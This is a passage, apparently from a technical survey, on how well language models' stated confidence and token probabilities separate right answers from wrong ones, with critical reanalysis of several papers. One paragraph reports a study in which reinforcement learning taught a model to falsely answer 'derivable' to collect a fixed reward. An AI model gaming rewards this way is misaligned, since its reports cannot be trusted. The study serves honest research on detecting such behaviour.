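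The result is an approximation, because the probabilities for the units digit apply only after a 9. If the model would always follow an 8 with a 0, the exact average is 90.8. More seriously, the formula cannot represent 100, because it counts a leading 1 as ten. A probability of 0.1 on that 1 would lower the score by about 8 points when it should raise it slightly. For a model that often writes 100, weighting whole numbers rather than separate digits is better, as in the example with 80, 90 and 100.

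Weighting the digits raised the number of distinct scores on SST-2 from 8 to 630, which gives a user many more possible thresholds. With the written numbers, one threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers and left an accuracy of 97.9%, while the next rejected 39.7% and left 98.7%. With weighted digits, a user could reach 98% by rejecting 28.1%. This example overstates the benefit, though, because the written numbers missed 98% by a single review.

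The researchers measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve over the four datasets. This area is the average accuracy of the remaining answers over all rejection rates. It was 0.713 for the written number and 0.736 for the weighted digits, a gain of 2.3 percentage points. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed.

The weighted digits also outperformed the probability of the category label, which had an area of 0.723 and an AUROC of 0.623. The confidence digits therefore carried some information that the label's probability did not. Similarly, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a Gemma model's activations just after its answer explained some of the variation in its stated confidence that token probabilities could not.

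### How ties changed the best method

The accuracy-rejection curve has points only where a threshold exists. Some researchers connect those points with straight lines, while others keep accuracy flat until the next threshold (stepwise interpolation). By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every answer has been rejected.

Connecting the points on the curve with straight lines can give a useless confidence score a large area. Suppose a model is right 65% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence, so a user can only keep all the answers or reject them all. The stepwise area is 0.65, but a straight line from 65% to 100% gives 0.825, which is higher than any method in the table achieved. The table's figures are for Qwen3-32B, for which a random score had a stepwise area of 0.652.

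| Method | Area, straight lines | Area, stepwise | Share of scores in the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across 4 samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated confidence, with two guesses requested | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average of 4 sampled stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Label-token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

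Agreement across four samples, which can take only four values, fell from first place to last when the researchers switched to stepwise interpolation. It also fell from first to last among the four methods they tried on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The label-token probability, which had almost no ties, rose from last place to third while its area under the curve stayed the same.

Stepwise interpolation is better than straight lines, but it slightly understates how well tied scores perform. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence of 95 and are right 90% of the time, while 40 have a confidence of 85 and are right 60% of the time. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve is 0.852 with steps and 0.906 with straight lines. A user who rejected tied answers in random order would get 0.872 on average.

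Some of the 2.3-point gain from weighting digits probably comes just from breaking ties, which adding a tiny random number to each score would also do, because AUROC barely improved. AUROC gives ties half credit, which is what random tie-breaking would earn on average.

Averaging several sampled confidence numbers approximates the weighted average without log-probabilities. With four samples, it nearly matched weighted digits on Qwen3-32B (0.734 against 0.736) but took four times the compute. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which returned no log-probabilities, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that averaging raised the stepwise area from 0.771 to 0.790. Asking for a confidence from 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100 didn't help, because the models then used even fewer distinct values.

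### Grades with no single right answer

Weighting by token probability can also improve numerical answers. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini grade 96,800 journal articles from their titles and abstracts, using the 1-to-4 scale of the United Kingdom's national research assessment. Research quality is disputed, and an article may have no single true grade. Because ChatGPT's grades cover a narrower range than the experts' and have a different average, the researchers measured rank correlation with expert judgement instead of accuracy. The national assessors had destroyed their grades for individual articles, so the researchers could compare ChatGPT's grades only with the average grade of each article's department.

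In one example, ChatGPT gave an article a grade of 3, with a probability of 0.99678 for 3, 0.00317 for 2 and 0.00005 for 4. Weighting each grade by its probability gives 2.997. Another article that ChatGPT also graded 3, but with more probability on 4 than on 2, would get a weighted grade slightly above 3. Weighting therefore ranks the many articles that have the same written grade.

The weighted grades correlated better with the department averages than the single grades from the same prompt did, and slightly better than grades from a prompt that let ChatGPT discuss the article first. They were the best of the methods tested in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles, but in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields.

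Asking ChatGPT to write out a percentage for each grade worked much worse. More than half of the replies gave the same four figures: 10% for grade 1, 20% for grade 2, 40% for grade 3 and 30% for grade 4. When asked to grade those articles, ChatGPT gave more than 90% of them a 3. Written distributions don't always fail this badly. The probabilities GPT-4.1 wrote out for puzzle pieces ranked its placements about as well as its token probabilities did.

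Very small differences between weighted grades are probably noise. When Thelwall and Yang sent the same request five times, the probability of grade 4 ranged from 8% to 18%, and the weighted grade from 3.08 to 3.18. Their comparison can't show whether weighting separates good articles from weaker ones within a department, because it assigns the same average to every article in a department.

### Training that pushes stated confidence towards 1

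Some training methods could remove the differences between the probabilities as well as those between the written numbers. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards those that a teacher model gives at each position in that response. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied versions in which the student and the teacher are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains a correct solution. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the solution and $y$ the student's response, training minimizes

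$$\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

The sum includes the tokens of the confidence statement. A teacher that has seen the solution puts most of its probability on numbers near 1, and the student learns to do the same without seeing the solution. In the example with 80, 90 and 100, the probability of 100 might rise to 0.99 on both questions, which would make the weighted averages nearly equal too.

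As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues replace the confidence number during training. They sample eight answers from the student and write the share that are right into both the student's response and the teacher's prompt. If six of the eight are right, the student learns to write 0.75.

The ranking measure is strict pairwise ranking, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Unlike AUROC, it gives ties no credit, so a model that always writes the same number scores 0 instead of 0.5. The table shows results for chemistry questions and for tasks that require calling software tools, with worked solutions as the extra information.

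| Model and task | Mean confidence: original | Distilled | With remedy | Strict pairwise ranking: original | Distilled | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.897 | 0.972 | 0.382 | 0.307 | 0.387 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.699 | 0.396 | 0.085 | 0.555 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.529 | 0.488 | 0.397 | 0.568 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | 0.911 | 0.981 | 0.891 | 0.351 | 0.503 | 0.580 |

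Distillation raised mean confidence in all four cases but raised accuracy more, so overconfidence fell each time. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, it fell from 59 to 48 percentage points. These results contradict the paper's claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse. Distillation improved ranking in two cases and worsened it in the other two. The remedy gave the best ranking in every case and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain or added to it.

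Strict pairwise ranking can't distinguish a tie from a wrong ordering. If its value is $s$, ties can make up anything from none of the pairs to all of the remaining $1-s$, so

$$s \le \mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1+s}{2}$$

For Qwen3-8B on tool tasks, AUROC was at most 0.543 after distillation and at least 0.555 with the remedy, so the remedy improved the ordering. In the other three cases, the possible AUROC ranges overlap, so the remedy may have done little more than break ties.

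The remedy's improvement in ranking also did not carry over to a new task. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool tasks and tested it on chemistry. Strict pairwise ranking was 0.353 with plain distillation and 0.348 with the remedy, although the remedy lowered ECE from 0.599 to 0.358. In the most extreme case, after plain distillation on chemistry and then on tool tasks, Qwen3-8B had a mean confidence of 0.999 on tool tasks and a strict pairwise ranking of 0.000.

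Zhang and colleagues did not measure the probabilities the model assigned to the possible confidence numbers. They discuss token probabilities mainly to argue that the remedy doesn't disturb the model's reasoning, and their evidence is that accuracy held up. Distillation may have erased the differences in these probabilities between questions, or it may only have made a number near 1 the most probable choice every time. Comparing the AUROC of the weighted average before and after distillation would show which happened.

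## Near-certain factual errors after post-training

Post-training can push both the probabilities of a model's answers and the confidence numbers it writes close to 1. A program that accepts every answer above a fixed threshold then accepts more wrong ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this in five pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. They asked the models 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which covers many obscure people, places and works, and 9,758 from the trivia set TriviaQA.

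The models had to answer with just a name. Each answer's score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and the researchers counted an error as near-certain if it scored 0.95 or more. Post-trained Mistral 7B, for example, gave 0.992 to Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*, and Qwen3 8B gave 0.987 to Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, though the capital is Regina. Two annotators checked 500 of these near-certain errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong.

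The threshold is looser than it sounds, because once a model has begun a name, the remaining tokens often have probabilities close to 1. A four-token name scores 0.95 if its first token has a probability of 0.82 and the other three have probabilities of 1.

### Conflicting error counts

Near-certain errors became at least ten times as common after post-training in every pair of models. The paper's main table and an appendix table that splits the results by dataset give different counts for the same models. The table in this section shows both sets of counts, with the pretrained model before each arrow and the post-trained model after it. The share columns divide the near-certain errors by all answers that scored at least 0.95.

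| Model | Errors, main table | Share wrong, main table | Errors, by dataset | Share wrong, by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 63 → 1,630 | 1.1% → 15.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 92 → 924 | 1.3% → 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 23 → 672 | 0.3% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 113 → 1,130 | 1.3% → 8.7% |

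The paper's headline increase of 10- to 35-fold comes from the main table, where Qwen3 8B has the largest increase, but in the table by dataset it has one of the smallest. The accuracies also conflict. Pretrained Mistral 7B answers 52.3% of all questions correctly in the main table, but only 28.5% on PopQA and 45.1% on TriviaQA in the table by dataset, and no average of those two can reach 52.3%. Accuracy falls after post-training in every pair in the main table but rises in every pair in the table by dataset. The exact multiples are therefore unreliable, though both tables show a large increase.

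Post-training also moved many right answers above 0.95, so the number of errors overstates how much less reliable near-certain answers became. In the main table, the share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose three- to tenfold. If the scores were calibrated, at most 5% of answers in this range would be wrong. All five pretrained models stayed within that limit, and none of the post-trained ones did.

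Part of the increase comes from the chat format of the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested the post-trained models on plain questions without the chat format and report the results in a third table, whose counts match the table by dataset. Near-certain errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 8B. That left 51%, 34% and 15% of the increase over the pretrained models. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the changed weights cause most of the increase. The comparison is also uneven, because the pretrained models' prompts included two worked examples and the plain prompts had none.

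On multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat format mattered less. When they asked models explicitly for their confidence, the post-trained versions were still worse calibrated, with or without the chat format.

### From 63 errors to 852

The developers of Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, published a version from each stage of its post-training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good replies. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies in which one is preferred. The third was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. The figures below come from Huang and colleagues' appendix table on training stages. The last two columns describe the first token of the answer.

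| Stage | Near-certain errors | Near-certain right answers, share of questions | Share of near-certain answers wrong | Entropy (nats) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63 | 6.5% | 4.1% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8.0% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 11.6% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 13.5% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

The pretrained model in the first row is the same Llama 3.1 8B that has 38 near-certain errors in the main table and 23 in the table by dataset. Within this table, though, the trend is steady, and answer length can't explain it because answers averaged about three tokens at every stage.

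The answers added to the near-certain group were less reliable with each stage of post-training. Errors made up 12% of the net addition after SFT, 17% after DPO and 24% after RLVR. This rise could come from damage to the ranking of answers by confidence, or from a stretch in confidence that is the same for every question. As the stretch grows, answers from further down an unchanged ranking pass the 0.95 threshold, and those answers are less likely to be right.

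DPO added the most errors, 363 of the 789, but SFT had already quadrupled the original number. The increase from SFT seems to conflict with the argument by Xie and colleagues that SFT favours calibration because it trains a model to match the frequencies in its data, while DPO and reinforcement learning favour overconfidence. When they applied SFT to Qwen3 4B, average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. But they trained the model on the same seven tasks they tested it on, including questions about whether its own answers were right. Tulu 3's SFT used a general mixture of good replies. Such replies usually come from a writer who knows the answer, so imitating them can teach a model to answer firmly whether or not it has learned the answer.

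Answer length can hide the change, as a second series shows. Mistral 7B made 186 near-certain errors before post-training, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The SFT version answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and words with several good alternatives lowered its average token probability. At a threshold of 0.80, it made slightly more confident errors than the pretrained model, 1,473 against 1,341.

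### Why DPO can keep widening a margin

In DPO, the model $\pi$ learns from a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ to the same prompt. A frozen copy from before this stage, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, serves as the reference. Training tries to increase

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

which is how far the log-probability gap between the two replies has widened since the start. The loss and its slope are

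$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta} = -\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The slope is negative at every finite $\Delta$, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues apply this to a fact that the reference model doesn't know, for which both replies start out about equally improbable. The pair still rewards a wider gap, and nothing in the loss checks whether the model has learned the fact. They conclude that the margin between the top two tokens grows without limit and the probability of the top token approaches 1.

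The proof shows only that a single pair has no finite best gap. The slope has no term for what the model knows, so the result applies equally to facts it knows and facts it doesn't. The slope also shrinks quickly in size, from 0.05 at $\Delta = 0$ to 0.0007 at $\Delta = 50$ when $\beta = 0.1$, and real training stops after a limited number of steps.

The theorem also doesn't connect the gap in a training pair to the margin between the top two tokens, let alone to that margin on a new question. If the preferred reply's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.005 while the rejected one's falls from 0.01 to 0.00005, $\Delta$ rises by 4.6 even though both replies have become less likely. According to *MaPPO* (2025), earlier studies found that DPO often lowers the preferred reply's probability.

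Ordinary text prediction has no finite best margin on a single example either, because its loss keeps falling until the correct token's probability reaches 1. Pretrained models can still be calibrated because similar passages continue differently in different documents, and the opposing updates balance. Updates from preference data can also balance when raters disagree. If 80% of raters prefer one reply, the best value of $\beta\Delta$ is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, so $\Delta$ is 13.9 when $\beta = 0.1$.

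In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO can become overconfident when the data contain only one side of a preference. With only a few judgements, a preference that 80% of people share can look unanimous, and the optimal policy under DPO then gives the rejected reply zero probability, however large $\beta$ is. They suggest stopping training early or using IPO, which has a squared loss with a finite target for the gap between the two replies.

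A different mechanism, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect, acts directly on the top two tokens. When training lowers the probability of an unlikely token, softmax redistributes that probability, mostly to the token that was already the most likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and one step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of the third. The step changes the three logits by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, and the probabilities become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 0.3 to 0.45, although the step targeted only the third.

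*SPS* (2026) extends the argument to whole sequences in reinforcement learning, where penalizing unlikely replies concentrates probability on the most likely one. The squeezing effect could thus contribute to the increases after both DPO and RLVR, but not after SFT, which only trains the model to imitate examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimize for them favour models that guess. This incentive explains why a model names someone when it doesn't know the answer, but not why it assigns the name a probability of 0.99.

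### Capping the margin

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to stop rewarding a pair once its gap is wide enough. They replace $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a cap

$$M = 3.8\,e^{-H/\ln|V|}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Above the cap the loss is flat, so the pair has no further effect. The cap is lower when the reference model was unsure.

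Post-trained Mistral 7B was trained further on 3,000 preference pairs. The table gives near-certain errors and accuracy on the 22,267 questions. Before this training, the model made 1,615 near-certain errors.

| Passes through the data | Errors, standard DPO | Errors, capped | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
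| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a 35.3% reduction in near-certain errors relative to standard DPO, was measured after eight passes, by which point standard DPO had badly overtrained the model. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4%. Compared with the starting model, the cap reduced near-certain errors by 3% after eight passes and 8% after ten. It mostly prevents new damage and does little to reverse the effects of earlier post-training. Even with the cap, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.279 after the first pass to 0.363 after the tenth.

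Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, a simpler change, worked about as well as the cap in a short run of one pass. Standard DPO produced 1,595 near-certain errors and the capped version produced 1,593. On Qwen3 8B, where standard DPO did not cause runaway margins, the cap made little difference.

### Ranking answers that all score above 0.95

A user who rejects answers below 0.95 can still try to rank the rest. Huang and colleagues tested several scores for ranking them, using 500 near-certain errors and 500 near-certain correct answers from each of two post-trained models, and report the results in an appendix table.

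| Score | AUROC, Mistral 7B | AUROC, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |
| Final-layer margin | 0.609 | 0.697 |
| Agreement across 10 samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |

Anyone who can see the full set of logits can compute final-layer entropy without access to the model's internals. Its slightly higher AUROC than answer probability could be due to chance, since each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.03.

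Among near-certain answers, answer probability still helps separate right from wrong, but only weakly. Another appendix table covers all answers with a probability above 0.95, of which 74.6% were right for Mistral 7B and 73.8% for Qwen3 8B. Rejecting the 20% of these answers with the lowest probability raised accuracy to 77.7% and 79.3%. The rejected answers included about 30% of Mistral 7B's errors and 37% of Qwen3 8B's. Rejecting the same share with a score that ranked every wrong answer below every right one would have raised accuracy to more than 92% in both models.

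These AUROCs are weak evidence of how well answer probability ranks all of a model's answers, because restricting the range removes the easy comparisons between a right answer above 0.95 and a wrong one far below it. In the main table, 45% of post-trained Mistral 7B's right answers score at least 0.95, compared with 11% of its wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, there is a 40% chance that only the right one scores at least 0.95, but only a 5% chance that both do.

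Answer probability would therefore have an AUROC over all answers of 0.68 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Qwen3 8B, even if it ranked answers with a probability below 0.95 no better than a coin flip. If it ranked those answers as well as it ranked the ones above the threshold, the AUROCs would be 0.76 and 0.83. The counts in the table by dataset imply much higher values, at least 0.87 and 0.93 under the coin-flip assumption, so the conflict between the tables affects these estimates too.

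The experiments with the cap give the most direct evidence that preference training can make answer probability worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Among answers with a probability above 0.95, the AUROC was 0.612 for a reference model, 0.564 after standard DPO and 0.714 with the cap. But each version of the model has a different set of answers above 0.95, so some of the difference may come from which answers were included.

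### Errors that repeat across samples

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers disagree. It groups answers with the same meaning and takes the entropy of the groups' shares. If seven of ten answers say Regina and three say Saskatoon, the entropy is 0.61 nats, and if all ten agree, it is zero. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models and 0.51 in post-trained ones. They sampled near-certain errors ten times each and found that 68% of the errors kept coming back unchanged.

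Much of this failure may come from how they chose the errors. For their analysis of the models' layers, they used near-certain errors that had repeated in at least five samples. They use the same label for the 500 errors in the detection test, so they probably chose those the same way. If so, any measure of agreement will do poorly, because the selection removed the errors it could have caught.

The agreement results are also inconsistent. For Qwen3 8B, the same table row lists an AUROC of 0.516 and a 95% error detection rate with no right answers flagged. That detection rate would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

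In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repetition by sampling 15 answers per question from four post-trained models and splitting the errors into those that were the same every time and those that varied. They measured how well several scores separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and a set of science questions.

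| Score | Errors that varied | Errors that always repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Among the scores that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied between samples and the worst at detecting errors that always repeated. The second result is nearly true by definition, because a wrong answer that every sample agrees on has a semantic entropy of zero, and no right answer can score lower. AUROC can then be at most 0.5, apart from small differences between the samples used for selection and those used for scoring.

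The AUROC over all errors is the average of the two columns, weighted by how common each kind of error is. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.52 on errors that repeated, so an even mix would give 0.72. Agreement is therefore still useful on short factual answers when many errors vary, and it works well after written reasoning. It works poorly for checking answers that have already passed a high probability threshold, because most errors in that group repeat.

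This problem may be more prominent in larger models. Tan and colleagues found that as models grew, errors that varied became much rarer, while errors that always repeated stayed about as common or increased slightly. A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5 14B always gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of those questions. Adding a second model's activations to the probe raised its AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

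### Information left in the activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, here to predict whether an answer is right. Tan and colleagues show that probes can detect errors that the output probabilities largely don't reveal. The probes did somewhat worse when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, so part of what they learn is specific to the training questions.

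Huang and colleagues first looked for a difference between right and wrong answers by applying the model's output layer to its intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. For both, the margin stayed near zero through about the first 85% of the layers and then rose above 4. This similarity is unsurprising because they had selected only answers with a final probability above 0.95.

Huang and colleagues found a difference between near-certain right answers and near-certain errors by training probes on 2,000 of each from Mistral 7B. At layers 16, 24 and 31, the probes' AUROC was 0.774, 0.786 and 0.804 after ten passes of standard DPO, and 0.779, 0.807 and 0.823 with the capped loss. All of these are well above the 0.661 for answer probability and 0.686 for entropy in post-trained Mistral 7B, though the tests used different sets of answers.

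Some of the probes' advantage may come from recognizing the type of question. In the table by dataset, PopQA accounts for 72% of post-trained Mistral 7B's near-certain errors but only 50% of its near-certain right answers. Knowing only which dataset a question came from would give an AUROC of 0.61. Huang and colleagues also report a probe for the base model that used 2,000 errors, many more than that model made above 0.95 in any of their tables. The base model may have been given another model's errors, so the probe's AUROC of up to 0.809 is not evidence about the base model's own errors.

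An experiment with reinforcement learning shows more clearly that information can survive training that removes it from the answers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately gave it a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. It received a reward for "underivable" only if it also listed everything that could be derived and a program accepted the list. When the fixed reward was higher than the average reward for trying, the model often learned to answer "derivable" almost every time, even when that was false.

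Before this training, the researchers fitted a probe to tell derivable statements from underivable ones. They then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. The probe still ranked the two kinds of statement with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but with its original cutoff it misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable statements as derivable. Training had shifted the scores but barely changed their order, so a new cutoff, chosen using some statements with known answers, would have corrected most of the errors.

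The probe did much better here than on factual errors, probably because the prompt contained everything needed to work out the answer. A model that never learned a fact has no right answer in its activations, so a probe can at best detect that the model is guessing.

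## Answer probabilities after written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final answer then mostly measures how well that answer follows from the question and the reasoning, so a conclusion can be as probable after faulty reasoning as after sound reasoning.

### Confidence in a conclusion

Suppose a model is asked how many days there are from February 28, 2028 to March 3, 2028. The answer is 4, because 2028 is a leap year. If the model must answer immediately, it gives 3 a probability of 0.55 and 4 a probability of 0.40. If it reasons first, it may write that 2028 is an ordinary year, so March 3 is three days after February 28. It then gives 3 a probability of 0.99. In another sample, its reasoning includes February 29, and it gives 4 a probability of 0.99.

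The 0.55 is P(answer | question), and the 0.99 is P(answer | question, reasoning). Both samples score 0.99, so the score doesn't distinguish the wrong answer from the right one. The model's uncertainty about the leap year affects which reasoning it writes, but hardly shows in the probability of the answer that follows.

Sampling the reasoning repeatedly recovers that doubt. If $r$ is a piece of reasoning, or trace, the overall probability that the model ends with answer $a$ is

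$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

When every trace makes its conclusion nearly certain, this sum is roughly the share of traces that lead to $a$. Agreement across samples estimates that share. If six in ten traces omit the leap day, the model answers 3 about 60% of the time. This can differ from the 0.55 from a direct answer, because the instruction to answer at once changes the prompt.

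The gap in probability between a model's top two answers can be very large after written reasoning. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 reasoned answers from Qwen2.5 7B to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, which the model answers correctly about a third of the time. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer to its question, its letter led the next-best letter by a median of at least 20.4 in log-probability. A lead of 20.4 makes the chosen letter about 700 million times as probable as the runner-up.

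Right answers were 5.9 percentage points more likely than wrong ones to have a margin above 10, so the margin still carried a little information. As a yes-or-no score, that cutoff has an AUROC of only 0.53. Among answers to the same question, the difference disappeared (−1.4 points, confidence interval −5.0 to 2.1). The margin therefore doesn't help choose between conflicting answers to one question, at least for this model.

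Reasoning often leads to the right answer, so a rise in confidence can be justified. But *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning also raised models' confidence in wrong answers, and by more than in right ones. One possible reason is that the probabilities of right answers tend to start closer to 1 and have less room to rise.

### Vision-language models with and without reasoning

The most detailed evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared two versions of Qwen3-VL 8B: an instruct version that answered directly and a version trained to reason first. They measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio. To compute it, one rejects answers from the least confident upward and plots the error rate of those that remain. The ratio is

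$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the score's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and a perfect score's curve}}$$

The score is 0 for a random ranking, 1 for a perfect one and negative for one worse than random. In the table, the instruct model's figure is before each arrow and the reasoning model's is after it. Agreement is calculated from ten samples per question.

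| Questions | Accuracy | PRR, answer probability | PRR, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 79.3% → 77.2% | 0.710 → 0.120 | 0.525 → 0.223 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9% → 56.0% | 0.525 → 0.110 | 0.436 → 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert subjects) | 38.1% → 56.6% | 0.450 → 0.357 | 0.107 → 0.455 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6% → 80.3% | 0.432 → 0.011 | 0.345 → 0.767 |

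On MathVista, answer probability lost nearly all its value for ranking answers, while agreement became much more useful. The reasoning model made fewer errors, and agreement detected those that remained well, so the loss can't be explained mainly by the remaining errors being harder to detect. On pets, answer probability also lost most of its value for ranking answers, even though accuracy hardly changed.

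The fall on MMMU-Pro was much smaller, and by AUROC it almost vanishes. Welch and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between score and correctness. If the scores have no ties and accuracy is $a$,

$$\rho = (2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1)\sqrt{3a(1-a)}$$

This gives an AUROC of 0.69 for the instruct model and 0.68 for the reasoning model on MMMU-Pro. On MathVista, the instruct model scores 0.67 and the reasoning model 0.46. The rejection ratio weights errors more heavily when they are among the most confident answers, so the damage on MMMU-Pro was probably concentrated among those answers.

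The two versions of Qwen3-VL have different weights, so training could account for some of these changes. Welch and colleagues therefore gave four instruct models the same questions with and without an instruction to reason. With the instruction, the rejection ratio of answer probability fell in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The rejection ratio of agreement rose in 12 combinations and fell in four, all on pets. Reasoning may add little to recognizing a breed, and a model that misreads the photograph may name the same wrong breed each time.

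Calibration changed in a similar way. Of the three measures compared, answer probability had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16 combinations without reasoning, while agreement had the lowest ECE in 13 with reasoning.

### Hiding the answer in the reasoning

Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call implicit answer conditioning. As the reasoning converges on an answer, that answer becomes easy to predict from the text, whether or not it is right. In one example, the model's confidence in a length of 3 inches rises as the reasoning settles on it, though the true length is 2 inches. On MathVista, average confidence in the eventual answer rose at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers.

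The rise must also vary from answer to answer for reasons unrelated to correctness, because a uniform rise would leave the ranking unchanged. One such reason is that the more often the reasoning mentioned an answer, the more probable that answer became, even among wrong answers.

Welch and colleagues tested this directly on about 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which the instruct version of Qwen3-VL 8B had mentioned its answer while reasoning. They masked every mention, kept the final answer fixed and recomputed its probability. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives rejection ratios for answer probability, including those from a repeat of the experiment on MathVista.

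| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer restored the ratio almost to its level without reasoning, while random masking helped only slightly. The questions, the answers and their correctness were the same with and without the mask, so the change must come from the masked text. This is good evidence that visible mentions of the answer cause much of the damage on these questions.

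The masking experiment covered only traces that named the answer, where the effect should be strongest, so it does not show that mentions cause the same share of the damage in other traces. With reasoning, the ratio was 0.241 on all of OK-VQA, compared with 0.141 on these traces. The comparison with no reasoning is also imprecise, because the model sometimes gives a different answer when it doesn't reason. When the researchers used the entropy of the answer's tokens as the score, masking raised the ratio only to 0.329, compared with 0.481 without reasoning.

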